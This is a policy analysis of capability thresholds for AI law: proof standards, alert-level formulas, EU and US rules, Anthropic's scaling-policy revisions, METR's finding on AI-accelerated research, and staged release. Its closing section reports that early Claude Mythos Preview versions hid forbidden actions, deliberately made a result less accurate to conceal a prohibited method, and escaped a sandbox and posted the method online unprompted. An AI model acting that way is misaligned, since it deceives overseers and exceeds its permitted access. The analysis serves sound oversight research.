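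Whether the duty starts depends on the proof standard. The table gives the smallest number of passes that would start it under each of three possible rules.

| Rule | Passes needed out of 50 | Does the duty apply at 18? |
|---|---|---|
| Applies unless the whole interval is below 40% | 14 | Yes |
| Applies if the observed score is at least 40% | 20 | No |
| Applies only if the whole interval is above 40% | 27 | No |

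A law that specified only "40 percent" could mean any of these. The difference between 14 and 27 passes is larger than most disagreements about where to set the threshold.

Both strict rules can misclassify models. The precautionary rule in the top row would apply to a model with a true pass rate of 30 percent, which is below the threshold, about two times in three. The rule in the bottom row, which requires proof that a model has crossed the threshold, would fail to apply to a model with a true pass rate of 50 percent about as often.

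The rules also give developers different incentives to test thoroughly. Under the precautionary rule, a developer whose model is below the threshold can escape the duty by running more tasks, which narrows the interval. At a pass rate of 36 percent, it would need nearly 600 tasks. If the regulator must prove that the model crossed the threshold, a small test protects the developer, because with ten tasks the model would have to pass eight before the duty applied.

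Real measurements can be even less conclusive than this example. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. For any threshold in that range, the standard of proof would have determined whether the duty applied.

The Wilson calculation also makes the result look more certain than it is. It treats the tasks as independent, but METR's came from about 80 families, some containing as many as 20 similar tasks. A model that can do one task in a family can often do the others, so 50 related tasks may provide only as much information as 20 unrelated ones. Repeating a task adds little information. The interval also accounts only for chance in which tasks the testers chose. If they failed to bring out the model's full ability, the whole interval is too low.

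AI companies have faced the same choice when applying their own policies. It seems sensible for a law to require stronger proof for more burdensome duties. An inconclusive result could be enough to require more testing, a confidential report or better protection against theft, which do little damage if the model turns out to be harmless. An order to withdraw a product that millions of people use needs stronger evidence, or at least a quick way to reverse it.

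### Setting the alert level below the danger level

Even a perfect measurement describes only the day of the test, and protections take time to build. The Code's Measure 4.1 therefore requires a safety margin that allows for later gains in capability, for inadequate elicitation and for safeguards that might fail. It doesn't say how large the margin should be. A simple formula can turn the first two considerations into a number:

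alert level = danger level / (e × 2^(t/d))

Here t is the time between tests plus the time needed to respond, d is the doubling time of the capability, and e is an allowance for elicitation. If e is 1.5, real users may get 50% more out of the model than the testers did.

Suppose that a model with a time horizon of 40 hours would be dangerous. This figure is only for illustration, and nobody has shown that danger begins there. The developer tests every six months and needs two more to put protections in place, so t is 8 months. With Kinniment and colleagues' doubling time of 3.6 months,

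2^(8/3.6) ≈ 4.67

1.5 × 4.67 ≈ 7.0

40 / 7.0 ≈ 5.7 hours

The duty should begin at a measured horizon of 5.7 hours, a seventh of the dangerous level of 40 hours. A model that scores just under 5.7 hours does not trigger the duty, but its true horizon may be 8.6 hours. If the developer's models improve at the usual pace, they will reach 40 hours eight months later, when the protections that follow the next test will be ready.

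The result is sensitive to the inputs.

| Change to the example | Alert level |
|---|---|
| None | 5.7 hours |
| Test every three months and respond in one | 12.3 hours |
| Doubling time of 7 months, roughly the pace from 2019 to 2025 | 12.1 hours |
| True horizons 2.3 times longer than measured, in addition to e | 2.5 hours |

Testing more often is the only one of these changes that a law can bring about, and it more than doubles the alert level. The law could let a developer choose to test more often in exchange for a narrower margin.

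The factor of 2.3 comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong. Accounting for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual engineers would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The formula's d is therefore more reliable than the measured level that a regulator would compare with the alert.

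The formula assumes that progress is smooth, but developers release models in steps. Cotra puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have risen to only about eight. Some of the difference may be measurement error, but a margin based on the average pace will sometimes be too small.

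The trend in the formula comes from comparing successive models, not from tracking one model over time. It is therefore a proxy for what the developer may build, or turn the existing model into, before the next test. If the law requires a test of every new or retrained model before anyone uses it, the formula no longer has to account for much of that growth. It still has to account for the improvement that users can achieve with better tools and more inference compute, which METR's trend doesn't measure separately.

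The formula may be unusable outside software. No comparable doubling time exists for coaching a novice to make a pathogen, and using the one for programming would give a precise answer with no basis. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. Experts would have to use their judgment to choose a margin for such capabilities, and explain their choice.

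A tenfold increase in task length does not always reflect the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a task takes a human only weakly predicts its difficulty for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The relationship is steadier above 30 minutes, which is reassuring for an alert at 5.7 hours. But METR's task set in March contained nothing longer than 30 hours, so a claim that a model had reached the danger level of 40 hours would have been an extrapolation.

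A drafter should also avoid counting the same uncertainty twice. If the duty applies whenever the test fails to rule out the alert level, the rule already accounts for chance in which tasks the testers chose. Making e larger for the same reason would lower the effective threshold further. It is cleaner to use the proof standard for sampling error and e only for weak elicitation.

With the example's figures, the alert would have gone off in early 2026, when Opus 4.6 overtook Opus 4.5. By November, the best public models reached 27 hours, which multiplying by 1.5 would have raised to about 40. Even a sevenfold margin would therefore have given only about nine months' warning, close to the eight the formula was designed to give. This match doesn't independently confirm the formula, because the doubling time comes partly from the same models and the November tasks were new.

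### The response and the deadline

The Code allows a developer to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon won't be, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to take appropriate steps before continuing. It may have to hold back the model, restrict access or withdraw it, and it must add safeguards and assess the risks again. These steps cover most of what a regulator could want, but the developer decides which are appropriate, and the measure sets no deadline.

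The legal deadline for protections has to match the one assumed in the safety margin. In the example, the alert level of 5.7 hours assumes the developer will have protections ready within two months. If the law allowed six months, t would rise to 12 months, and the developer's models could reach a horizon of about 86 hours before the protections were in place. The alert level would have to fall to 2.6 hours to compensate. Legislators who extend a deadline late in negotiations may not notice that they have also weakened the threshold.

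The Code requires a developer to explain to the EU's AI Office, before release, why a model's risks are acceptable and to list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. For instance, a developer might write that its explanation depends on the model failing a certain laboratory task. If the model later succeeds at that task, the explanation no longer holds by the developer's own account. A law could make the response more specific by requiring a new assessment within a fixed time once a listed condition is met.

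### Tiers, designations and classified benchmarks

Under Measure 4.1, a developer's tiers must be measurable and cover each of the four named harms, and at least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. The developer must justify the tiers and the margin, and can't proceed until it has found the risks acceptable. This is formally a precautionary standard of proof, but the developer making the finding also wants to sell the model, and two developers can define the same tier at different levels.

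Article 51 lets the European Commission decide whether an individual model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and designate it if they are. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for the class or poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must give its reasons and describe the facts. The Commission may then investigate, but the article doesn't require it to.

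Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider when deciding whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk. Some criteria measure capability directly, such as benchmark results, autonomy and the ability to learn new tasks. Others help predict it, including the number of parameters, the amount of data and the training compute. The list also includes the number of users, and a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it. The annex sets no weights for the criteria and no threshold for any capability. This makes designation flexible enough to cover an efficient model with an unexpected ability, but also hard to predict. A designated model is subject to the general set of duties for systemic-risk models, whichever ability prompted the alert.

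The American executive order of June 2, 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", comes closer to a tripwire in that it concerns a single kind of capability. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) administers classified benchmarks under the order. An article on longform.social says the benchmarks are used to decide which models the order covers, but the order doesn't specify what a model must be able to do to qualify and leaves that decision to the NSA in consultation with others. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that the NSA and several other agencies had 60 days, until August 1, to carry out their part.

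Covered status depends on an expert tester's measurement of a named capability, but it carries almost no duties. The review before release is voluntary, and Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* notes that the order forbids turning the scheme into mandatory licensing or preclearance. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) still advises developers to prepare for the benchmarking and to consider allowing for up to 30 days of government access in their release plans. The firm thinks the framework could become a basis for more substantial federal oversight.

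| | EU Code tiers | EU designation | U.S. executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm or capability | Four named harms, plus others the developer identifies | Systemic risk in general | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Test | State-of-the-art evaluations | Any evidence relevant to Annex XIII | Classified benchmarks |
| Who sets the level | Developer | Commission, case by case | NSA, with other agencies |
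| Response | Hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, and add safeguards | Standard duties for the class | Voluntary government access before release |

Secrecy has advantages for a hacking benchmark. Published tasks can end up in training data, and a detailed account of what the government considers dangerous might help attackers. But developers can't plan for a threshold they can't see, and outsiders can't tell whether the NSA treats two companies alike. If the duties were legally binding, the government would probably need to publish the threshold and the standard of proof, even if it kept the tasks secret.

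### Writing the rule before the tests are ready

None of these texts contains a numerical capability threshold. An obvious reason is that there are no agreed tests on which a legislature could base one, and critics can fairly ask whether it should write the trigger before such tests exist.

A statute that had named the tasks behind METR's first time-horizon chart, published in March 2025, would have needed an amendment within about a year. By March 2026, models were doing so well that METR described the tasks as nearing saturation, the point at which a test can no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones. Nguyen and Fithian note that the original chart ended in May with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and in November METR published results on harder tasks. New tests are also expensive. Timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 40 hours would require 4,000 hours of skilled work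 before any model attempted one.

The usual reply is that a statute can fix the procedure and let an agency update the tests. Legislators would specify the harm, the standard of proof, the response and the deadline, which mostly depend on how much risk the public should bear. The agency would choose the tasks and elicitation methods, which are technical and change quickly. The EU already does this in part. The Commission can amend the criteria in Annex XIII without new legislation, and the Code's "state-of-the-art" standard rises as methods improve.

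This is a good answer for capabilities such as hacking, where several organizations can build reasonable tests and the difficulty is keeping them current. But an agency that replaces the tasks can change the threshold even if the number stays the same, since passing 40 percent of harder tasks takes more capability. One safeguard is to run the old and new tests on the same models and adjust the required percentage to match. METR did something similar in January, when it re-estimated the horizons of 14 earlier models on its revised task set. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals.

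The agency might also never publish a test, because it lacks staff or the government changes, so the statute needs a default. It could keep the previous test in force or let the developer propose one for the agency to approve. If a model has passed every practical test, the law could treat the capability as present, as Karnofsky suggests.

Delegation to an agency helps least where nobody knows how to build a valid test, because the agency has nothing to update. Large-scale manipulation may be an example, since its effects depend on millions of people and on what else they see. A precise-looking threshold would only hide the fact that officials were using their judgment. For such harms, reporting duties and discretionary designation are probably more honest than an automatic trigger.

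### An annotated specimen clause

The clause below is an illustration with placeholder numbers, and no legislature has proposed it. It would need another section to define a "covered model", perhaps by training compute, and to name an agency to enforce the duty.

| Illustrative text | Note |
|---|---|
| **(1) Harm.** This section concerns the risk that a model enables people without expert training to disable computer systems that provide power, water or medical care. | Naming the attackers and the targets tells testers what kind of tasks to build. |
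| **(2) Capability.** The relevant capability is completing a network intrusion, from finding a flaw to controlling the target system, without human help. | A tool that only finds flaws, which defenders also need, does not trigger the duty. |
| **(3) Test.** An independent evaluator shall run the Agency's current intrusion test before the developer first uses the model, including internally, and every six months afterwards. The test shall contain at least 50 tasks, no two from the same family. | Unrelated tasks make the confidence interval more trustworthy. |
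| **(4) Elicitation.** The evaluator shall test a version without trained refusals, and shall use at least the time, tools and computing power that the Agency specifies for a skilled criminal group. | The Agency can raise the budget as attackers' methods improve. |
| **(5) Alert level.** The alert level is a pass rate of 40 percent, unless the Agency sets another by regulation. The Agency shall keep it far enough below the level it considers dangerous to allow for eight months of progress and for incomplete elicitation, and shall publish its reasoning. | Eight months is the six between tests plus the two allowed in paragraph (7). |
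| **(6) Proof.** A model has reached the alert level unless the whole 95 percent Wilson interval for its pass rate is below that level. | On a 50-task test, 14 passes are enough. A model that passes 18 is covered. |
| **(7) Response.** Within 7 days of the result, the developer shall notify the Agency and limit access to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Within 60 days, it shall either satisfy the Agency that its safeguards withstand the group described in paragraph (4) or withdraw the model. | The first step is quick and reversible, which makes the low standard of proof easier to defend. |
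| **(8) Updating.** The Agency shall review the test every year. Before replacing it, the Agency shall run both tests on the same models and adjust the alert level to match. The existing test remains in force until the Agency has done so. | An update cannot move the threshold unnoticed, and a delay leaves the duty in place. |

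## How capability thresholds have worked at AI companies

AI companies have been applying rules of this kind to themselves since 2023. By early 2025, up to 20 had signed the pledge from the AI summit in Seoul to publish such rules, according to *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025). The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the main trial so far of triggers based on measured capabilities, but an imperfect one, because each company chose its own thresholds, interpreted its own tests and could change its policy.

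### The thresholds and the responses

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, has four thresholds. For each, the company lists what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and, separately, what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| What AI systems can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its 2025 protections, including filters on dangerous requests and answers | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
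| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Extend the same protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the worst threats | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, with security that could probably resist many state hackers |
| Sabotage important work, with enough access and autonomy to make a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the systems' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the risk | Make a strong argument that the systems will not do this |
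| Fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, with AI research as the test case | Log and analyze all critical AI development, pursue ambitious security research, and publish externally reviewed risk reports | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed thieves, company insiders up to the chief executive, and the models themselves |

Anthropic does not promise to follow the right-hand column unilaterally. None of the four thresholds concerns hacking, the ability that led the company to limit the release of its Claude Mythos Preview model in 2026.

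OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, reducing its four grades of risk to two, High and Critical. Both apply to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. A model reaches High in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat.

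The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" for weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research. The company also sets alert thresholds below these levels as a safety margin. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company prepares a response. A model that reaches a critical capability level needs a reviewed safety argument before release.

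Both companies said their safeguards could depend on what rivals did. OpenAI could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Since February 2025, Google DeepMind has warned that it might not adopt some protections unless others adopted them too.

### Two precautionary activations in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025 with the safeguards it called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. It hadn't established that the model could significantly help a novice make a weapon, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for every earlier model.

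That was enough under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood that month. The company could release or even store a model only if the model's abilities were far enough from the thresholds or the stronger safeguards were in place. This is the specimen clause's precautionary standard of proof, stated in words rather than numbers. Anthropic had adopted this standard in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

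Anthropic had its ASL-3 safeguards ready because it had started early. In October 2024, it published a plan for access controls, real-time filters on requests and answers, slower monitoring of conversations, and rapid fixes for newly found jailbreaks. It later judged that the safeguards had been feasible at reasonable cost.

Eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the standard's security requirements. The earlier version had exempted the company only from having to stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version exempted it from having to stop any sophisticated insider, whether or not a state had recruited them. Anthropic argued that a novice was more likely to obtain a weapon through a jailbreak open to many users than through theft of the model by one of the few employees capable of it. That argument is reasonable as far as weapons are concerned, but the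 change made the standard easier to meet just before it was due to apply.

A blog post titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's report of that month disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier. The company retrospectively raised its estimate of the risk from known weapons, though not above "low".

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry and activated the corresponding safeguards, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In both cases, the company's duty took effect because the model might be dangerous, without proof that it was.

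In February 2025, companies were arguing that their models were safe because they were incapable of causing serious harm. Painter, METR's policy director, already thought this argument was getting harder to make for nearly every threat. METR had spent months building AI-research tasks that took skilled people eight hours, and models already did about as well on them as those people did in their first two hours. Painter suggested that companies might need thresholds based on how people use a model, or on incident reports.

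More testing did not settle the question about biology either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Legislators should probably plan for cases that better tests do not resolve before newer models are released.

### The 2026 rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3. The old policy had committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Version 3 dropped that commitment, turned the more demanding measures into recommendations for the industry, and committed Anthropic only to what it expected to achieve alone.

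Anthropic (2026) attributed the change partly to the "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. It had hoped that governments and rivals would act once a model crossed one, but they were not persuaded by inconclusive test results. It also said that American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and that one company alone might be unable to provide the protections required at later thresholds. Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which had judged security against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". The company wrote that it could have defined the later safeguards to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

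Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy added disclosure requirements. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months covering its models, its safeguards and its reasons for thinking the benefits justify the risks. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress. If the company decides that the industry's overall risk is high and relies on the argument that its own models add little to that risk, it must describe what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must then approve the report.

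Anthropic's policy still includes a duty to delay, but the duty depends on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the AI-research threshold, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections match theirs. In a close race where some competitors are careless, which may be the most likely case, the policy does not require a delay, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider one. The company also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

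Anthropic still watches the same quantity but weakened the duty that quantity triggers. It also added a second condition, the state of its rivals, which is harder to measure.

### A threshold for the speed of AI research

The AI-research threshold matters more than the others because crossing it could help models reach the others sooner. If AI improves AI, a developer can rule out far fewer capabilities in its next model.

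Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two situations. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires that:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" capabilities improving at double the rate it would expect without major contributions from AI, and at double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without them
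- it must be plausible that automated research substantially caused the doubling
- a continuation of the trend must seem likely to bring even more acceleration

Because it includes the words "or expect", the rule has both a measured trigger (an observed doubling) and a predictive one (an expected doubling). The predictive trigger can start the company's response before any existing model shows the ability.

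Doubling the rate of progress is also a higher bar than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much training compute and three times better algorithms, which multiply to a ninefold gain. Double the rate means two such years in one:

9 × 9 = 81

If compute still only triples, the algorithms must improve by a factor of 81 / 3 = 27, which is three normal years of progress in one year.

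Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes this a step further. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labor. Suppose both matter equally, so that

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

With experiment compute fixed, tripling the speed takes nine times the labor. Cotra's range is four to nine times at the start, rising to perhaps ten as the easy discoveries run out. Staff at Anthropic informally put the boost from internal models at about twelve. These are rough figures from a very simple model, but they suggest that AI may already be speeding up the researchers' work several times over by the time overall progress has doubled, so an observed doubling would be a late signal. Anthropic concedes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with milder responses, might be sensible.

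### The threshold fires

In May 2026, METR, an outside reviewer, found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). The report drew on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and wording. METR also found that the report's argument overlooked substantial acceleration short of full automation and relied substantially on evidence that was not public.

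In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up its research, but put the speedup below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. The public wording was defensible as a best guess, but it left out the uncertainty, which was what readers watching the threshold most needed to know.

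METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. It also said the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold", which is apparently the same factor of two.

METR published that review on November 5 alongside a much larger study. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

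Most of the public evidence comes from an index that combines benchmark scores. Progress on this index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

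Whether 1.9 meets a threshold of 2 depends on the standard of proof, which Anthropic's policy doesn't specify. A precautionary rule would treat the threshold as met because the interval includes 2, but a rule based on the best estimate would not. METR's baseline and its focus on well-specified tasks also don't exactly match the policy's definition.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take METR's word for much of the case. Anthropic wanted to avoid releasing information that could speed up other developers. That is a safety concern as well as a commercial one, because faster AI research is the danger the threshold is meant to address.

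On November 6, Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study or see the unredacted version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Earlier that week, in documents for its planned stock offering, the company had said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on November 10 it announced that it had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic attributes the decision to its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than to its observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR (2026) had also thought it unlikely that this model could fully automate AI research.

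The two statements are compatible, because one is about a model and the other is about the company's research as a whole, but they leave it unclear which duties began. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if it covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the AI-research threshold. The commitments to delay also refer to highly capable models, including any the company will develop imminently. A company that has met the threshold only on the basis of a forecast, and says its newest model has not crossed it, could argue that some of these duties have not started. A law that allows a forecast to trigger a duty should state what the duty covers before any model qualifies.

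If METR was right about July, almost four months passed before Anthropic said it had met the threshold. At its recent pace, METR's measure of AI time horizons would have about doubled in that time. The delay alone would use up nearly half of the eight-month margin in the specimen clause.

It's also doubtful that the response was ready. By April, Anthropic had launched the security research projects in its plan for this threshold, but it had written in the policy that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

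### Retreat or learning

Anthropic has revised its triggers often, and its changelog gives a reason for each revision.

| Date | Earlier rule | Later rule | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model that can copy itself and survive without human help needs stronger safeguards | Such a model needs more testing and faster preparation | The ability, at the level first chosen, did not justify the safeguards |
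| October 2024 | Full assessment every three months | Every six months of improvements, or after a fourfold rise in effective compute | Frequent deadlines left too little time to improve the tests |
| October 2024 | Sixfold buffer below a threshold | Informal estimate of future gains | Nobody could predict the right buffer with confidence |
| May 2025 | Security covers most insiders | Security does not cover sophisticated insiders | Theft by employees added little to the risks in question |
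| July 2026 | Unclear whether AI's help counts if it only offsets a slowdown | It does not count | The threshold should capture progress that feeds on itself |

Each of these changes made the rule looser or narrower, but others made it stricter or broader. Anthropic added the AI-research threshold in 2024 and a threshold for weapons programs run by moderately resourced states in 2025. In April 2026, it gave the Trust power to request outside reviews. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust did not use that power for the August report. METR did review parts of the report under other arrangements.

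Critics who see a retreat can point to the timing. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI-research threshold, but that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it liked. It replaced the policy two weeks later. A commitment to stop matters only when stopping is expensive, and the company withdrew its commitment before then. It also stands to gain from the ability it is supposed to guard against. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's offering documents to mean that self-improving AI research is the core of its business plan and that the alternative is losing to rivals.

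The defenders' best argument is that one company pausing alone could make the world less safe. If the most careful developer stops and others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), adds that a leading company can pull others toward better practices. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Defenders can also cite Painter's observation that these policies led companies to hire and spend more on security, because leaders could see that missing protections might one day delay a product. And Anthropic published sabotage risk reports for its strongest models before any threshold required them.

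Learning explains many of the smaller changes well. Developers didn't know how to calculate a sixfold buffer, and a rule that forces rushed tests isn't worth keeping. Learning explains the loss of the unconditional commitment less well. Ambiguous tests were part of Anthropic's case, but the old policy already required safeguards when tests were ambiguous, and the company had applied them successfully in 2025. Its estimate of what governments and competitors would do had changed. That may be a good reason to abandon a promise, but it is about competition and would apply equally to a model that everyone agreed was dangerous.

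### What a legislator can infer

The clearest lesson is that a statute that sets a threshold now and leaves the response for later could fail in the same way Anthropic's policy did. Anthropic described its ASL-3 safeguards in detail some time before it needed them, and had them working in time. It left the next levels largely undefined, planning to define them later, and then found that it might be unable to meet them.

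The record also supports a precautionary standard of proof, at least for moderate duties, since companies applied one to their own products and continued to sell them. It offers much less support for applying that standard to severe duties, such as withdrawing a model or halting training. No company in these cases did either because a model crossed a threshold before its safeguards were ready, so nobody knows whether one would. A company's willingness to add filters as a precaution is weak evidence that it would give up a product.

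Legislators also can't tell how often thresholds should have been triggered but weren't. Companies themselves disclosed most of the known lapses, so a company with weaker tests or less candor would appear to have fewer. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year of using thresholds and found that one round of tests was three days late and that some evaluations had left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged that these lapses had little effect.

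Outside review helped, but the company could set the terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review, but it made no redactions. For the larger study, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. These arrangements are useful models for a law, which could guarantee the access and the right to publish that METR had to negotiate.

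Companies would behave differently under a law, in ways this trial can't reveal. A developer facing fines has more reason to dispute a doubtful result and to word its reports cautiously than one following its own policy. But a law would also remove some of the pressure that led Anthropic to give up its unconditional commitment, because it would bind Anthropic's domestic competitors too. Foreign developers would not face such rules unless they sold their models in the same market or their own governments adopted similar ones.

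## Releasing a model in stages, and the record of staged drug approval

When tests suggest that a model may be dangerous, a developer can let a few people use it first and widen access as evidence comes in. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability. Staged release is new for AI, but American law has required drug companies to test their products in stages since the 1960s. Regulators therefore have decades of records on what happens when a drug goes on sale before the evidence is complete.

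### Five stages of access

| Who has the model | Evidence this yields | What would justify moving on | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | How the model behaves in real work, including rare misbehavior | Testing and monitoring reveal nothing the company can't contain | Yes, apart from any damage already done |
| Outside testers | Whether independent experts can get more out of the model, or get past its safeguards | Testers had enough time and access, and the developer fixed what they found | Yes |
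| Vetted users | What skilled people achieve with it in real settings | Safeguards can withstand hostile users, and defenders have had time to prepare | Mostly, since the developer knows who the users are |
| Anyone, through a service the developer runs | How a very large number of people use and misuse it | The risk would be acceptable even with every safeguard removed | Yes, within hours, but users keep what the model has already given them |
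| Anyone who downloads the weights | Independent research, and whatever misuse comes to light | No further stage | No |

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice lists staged access as one example of a safety mitigation. A developer might limit the model to vetted users at first, or hold back the weights. Developers who sign the Code must adopt appropriate mitigations, but they don't have to use staged access in every case. California's SB 53 doesn't require staged access.

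### What testing Mythos Preview found

Early results during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable. Anthropic worried that the model might damage the company's own systems, so it spent 24 hours reviewing the model's behavior before allowing wide internal use, the first time it had done such a review. The model passed, and staff began using it on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes problems found during internal testing. In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, early versions did something they appeared to recognize as forbidden and then tried to hide it. One version used a prohibited method to get the exact answer to an estimation question, then reasoned that the answer it submitted shouldn't be too accurate.

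A short review can easily miss behavior this rare. If something happens with probability p in each interaction, the chance of not seeing it in n interactions is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when

n ≈ 3 / p

If an event occurs once in 100,000 interactions, testers would need about 300,000 interactions to be 95 percent sure of seeing it. People can't examine that many closely in a day, but a large company using the model all day may reach that number fairly soon.

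Internal access also carries risks. In one test, an early version of the model followed an instruction to break out of a sealed-off computer and contact the researcher. It then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

The standard hacking tests could measure little more, since Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used from one public benchmark in each of ten attempts. Anthropic learned more from a test on real software, in which it gave the model a set of crashes in the Firefox browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done this twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did it reliably. However, almost every success used the same two flaws, and the test left out some of the browser's defenses.

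Outside testers found that an early version of the model could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. No other leading model had done this, though the simulated networks had no active defenders. The model failed in a simulation of industrial equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. But it was still improving as testers let it process more text, so these failures didn't establish an upper limit. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published separately, reports significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

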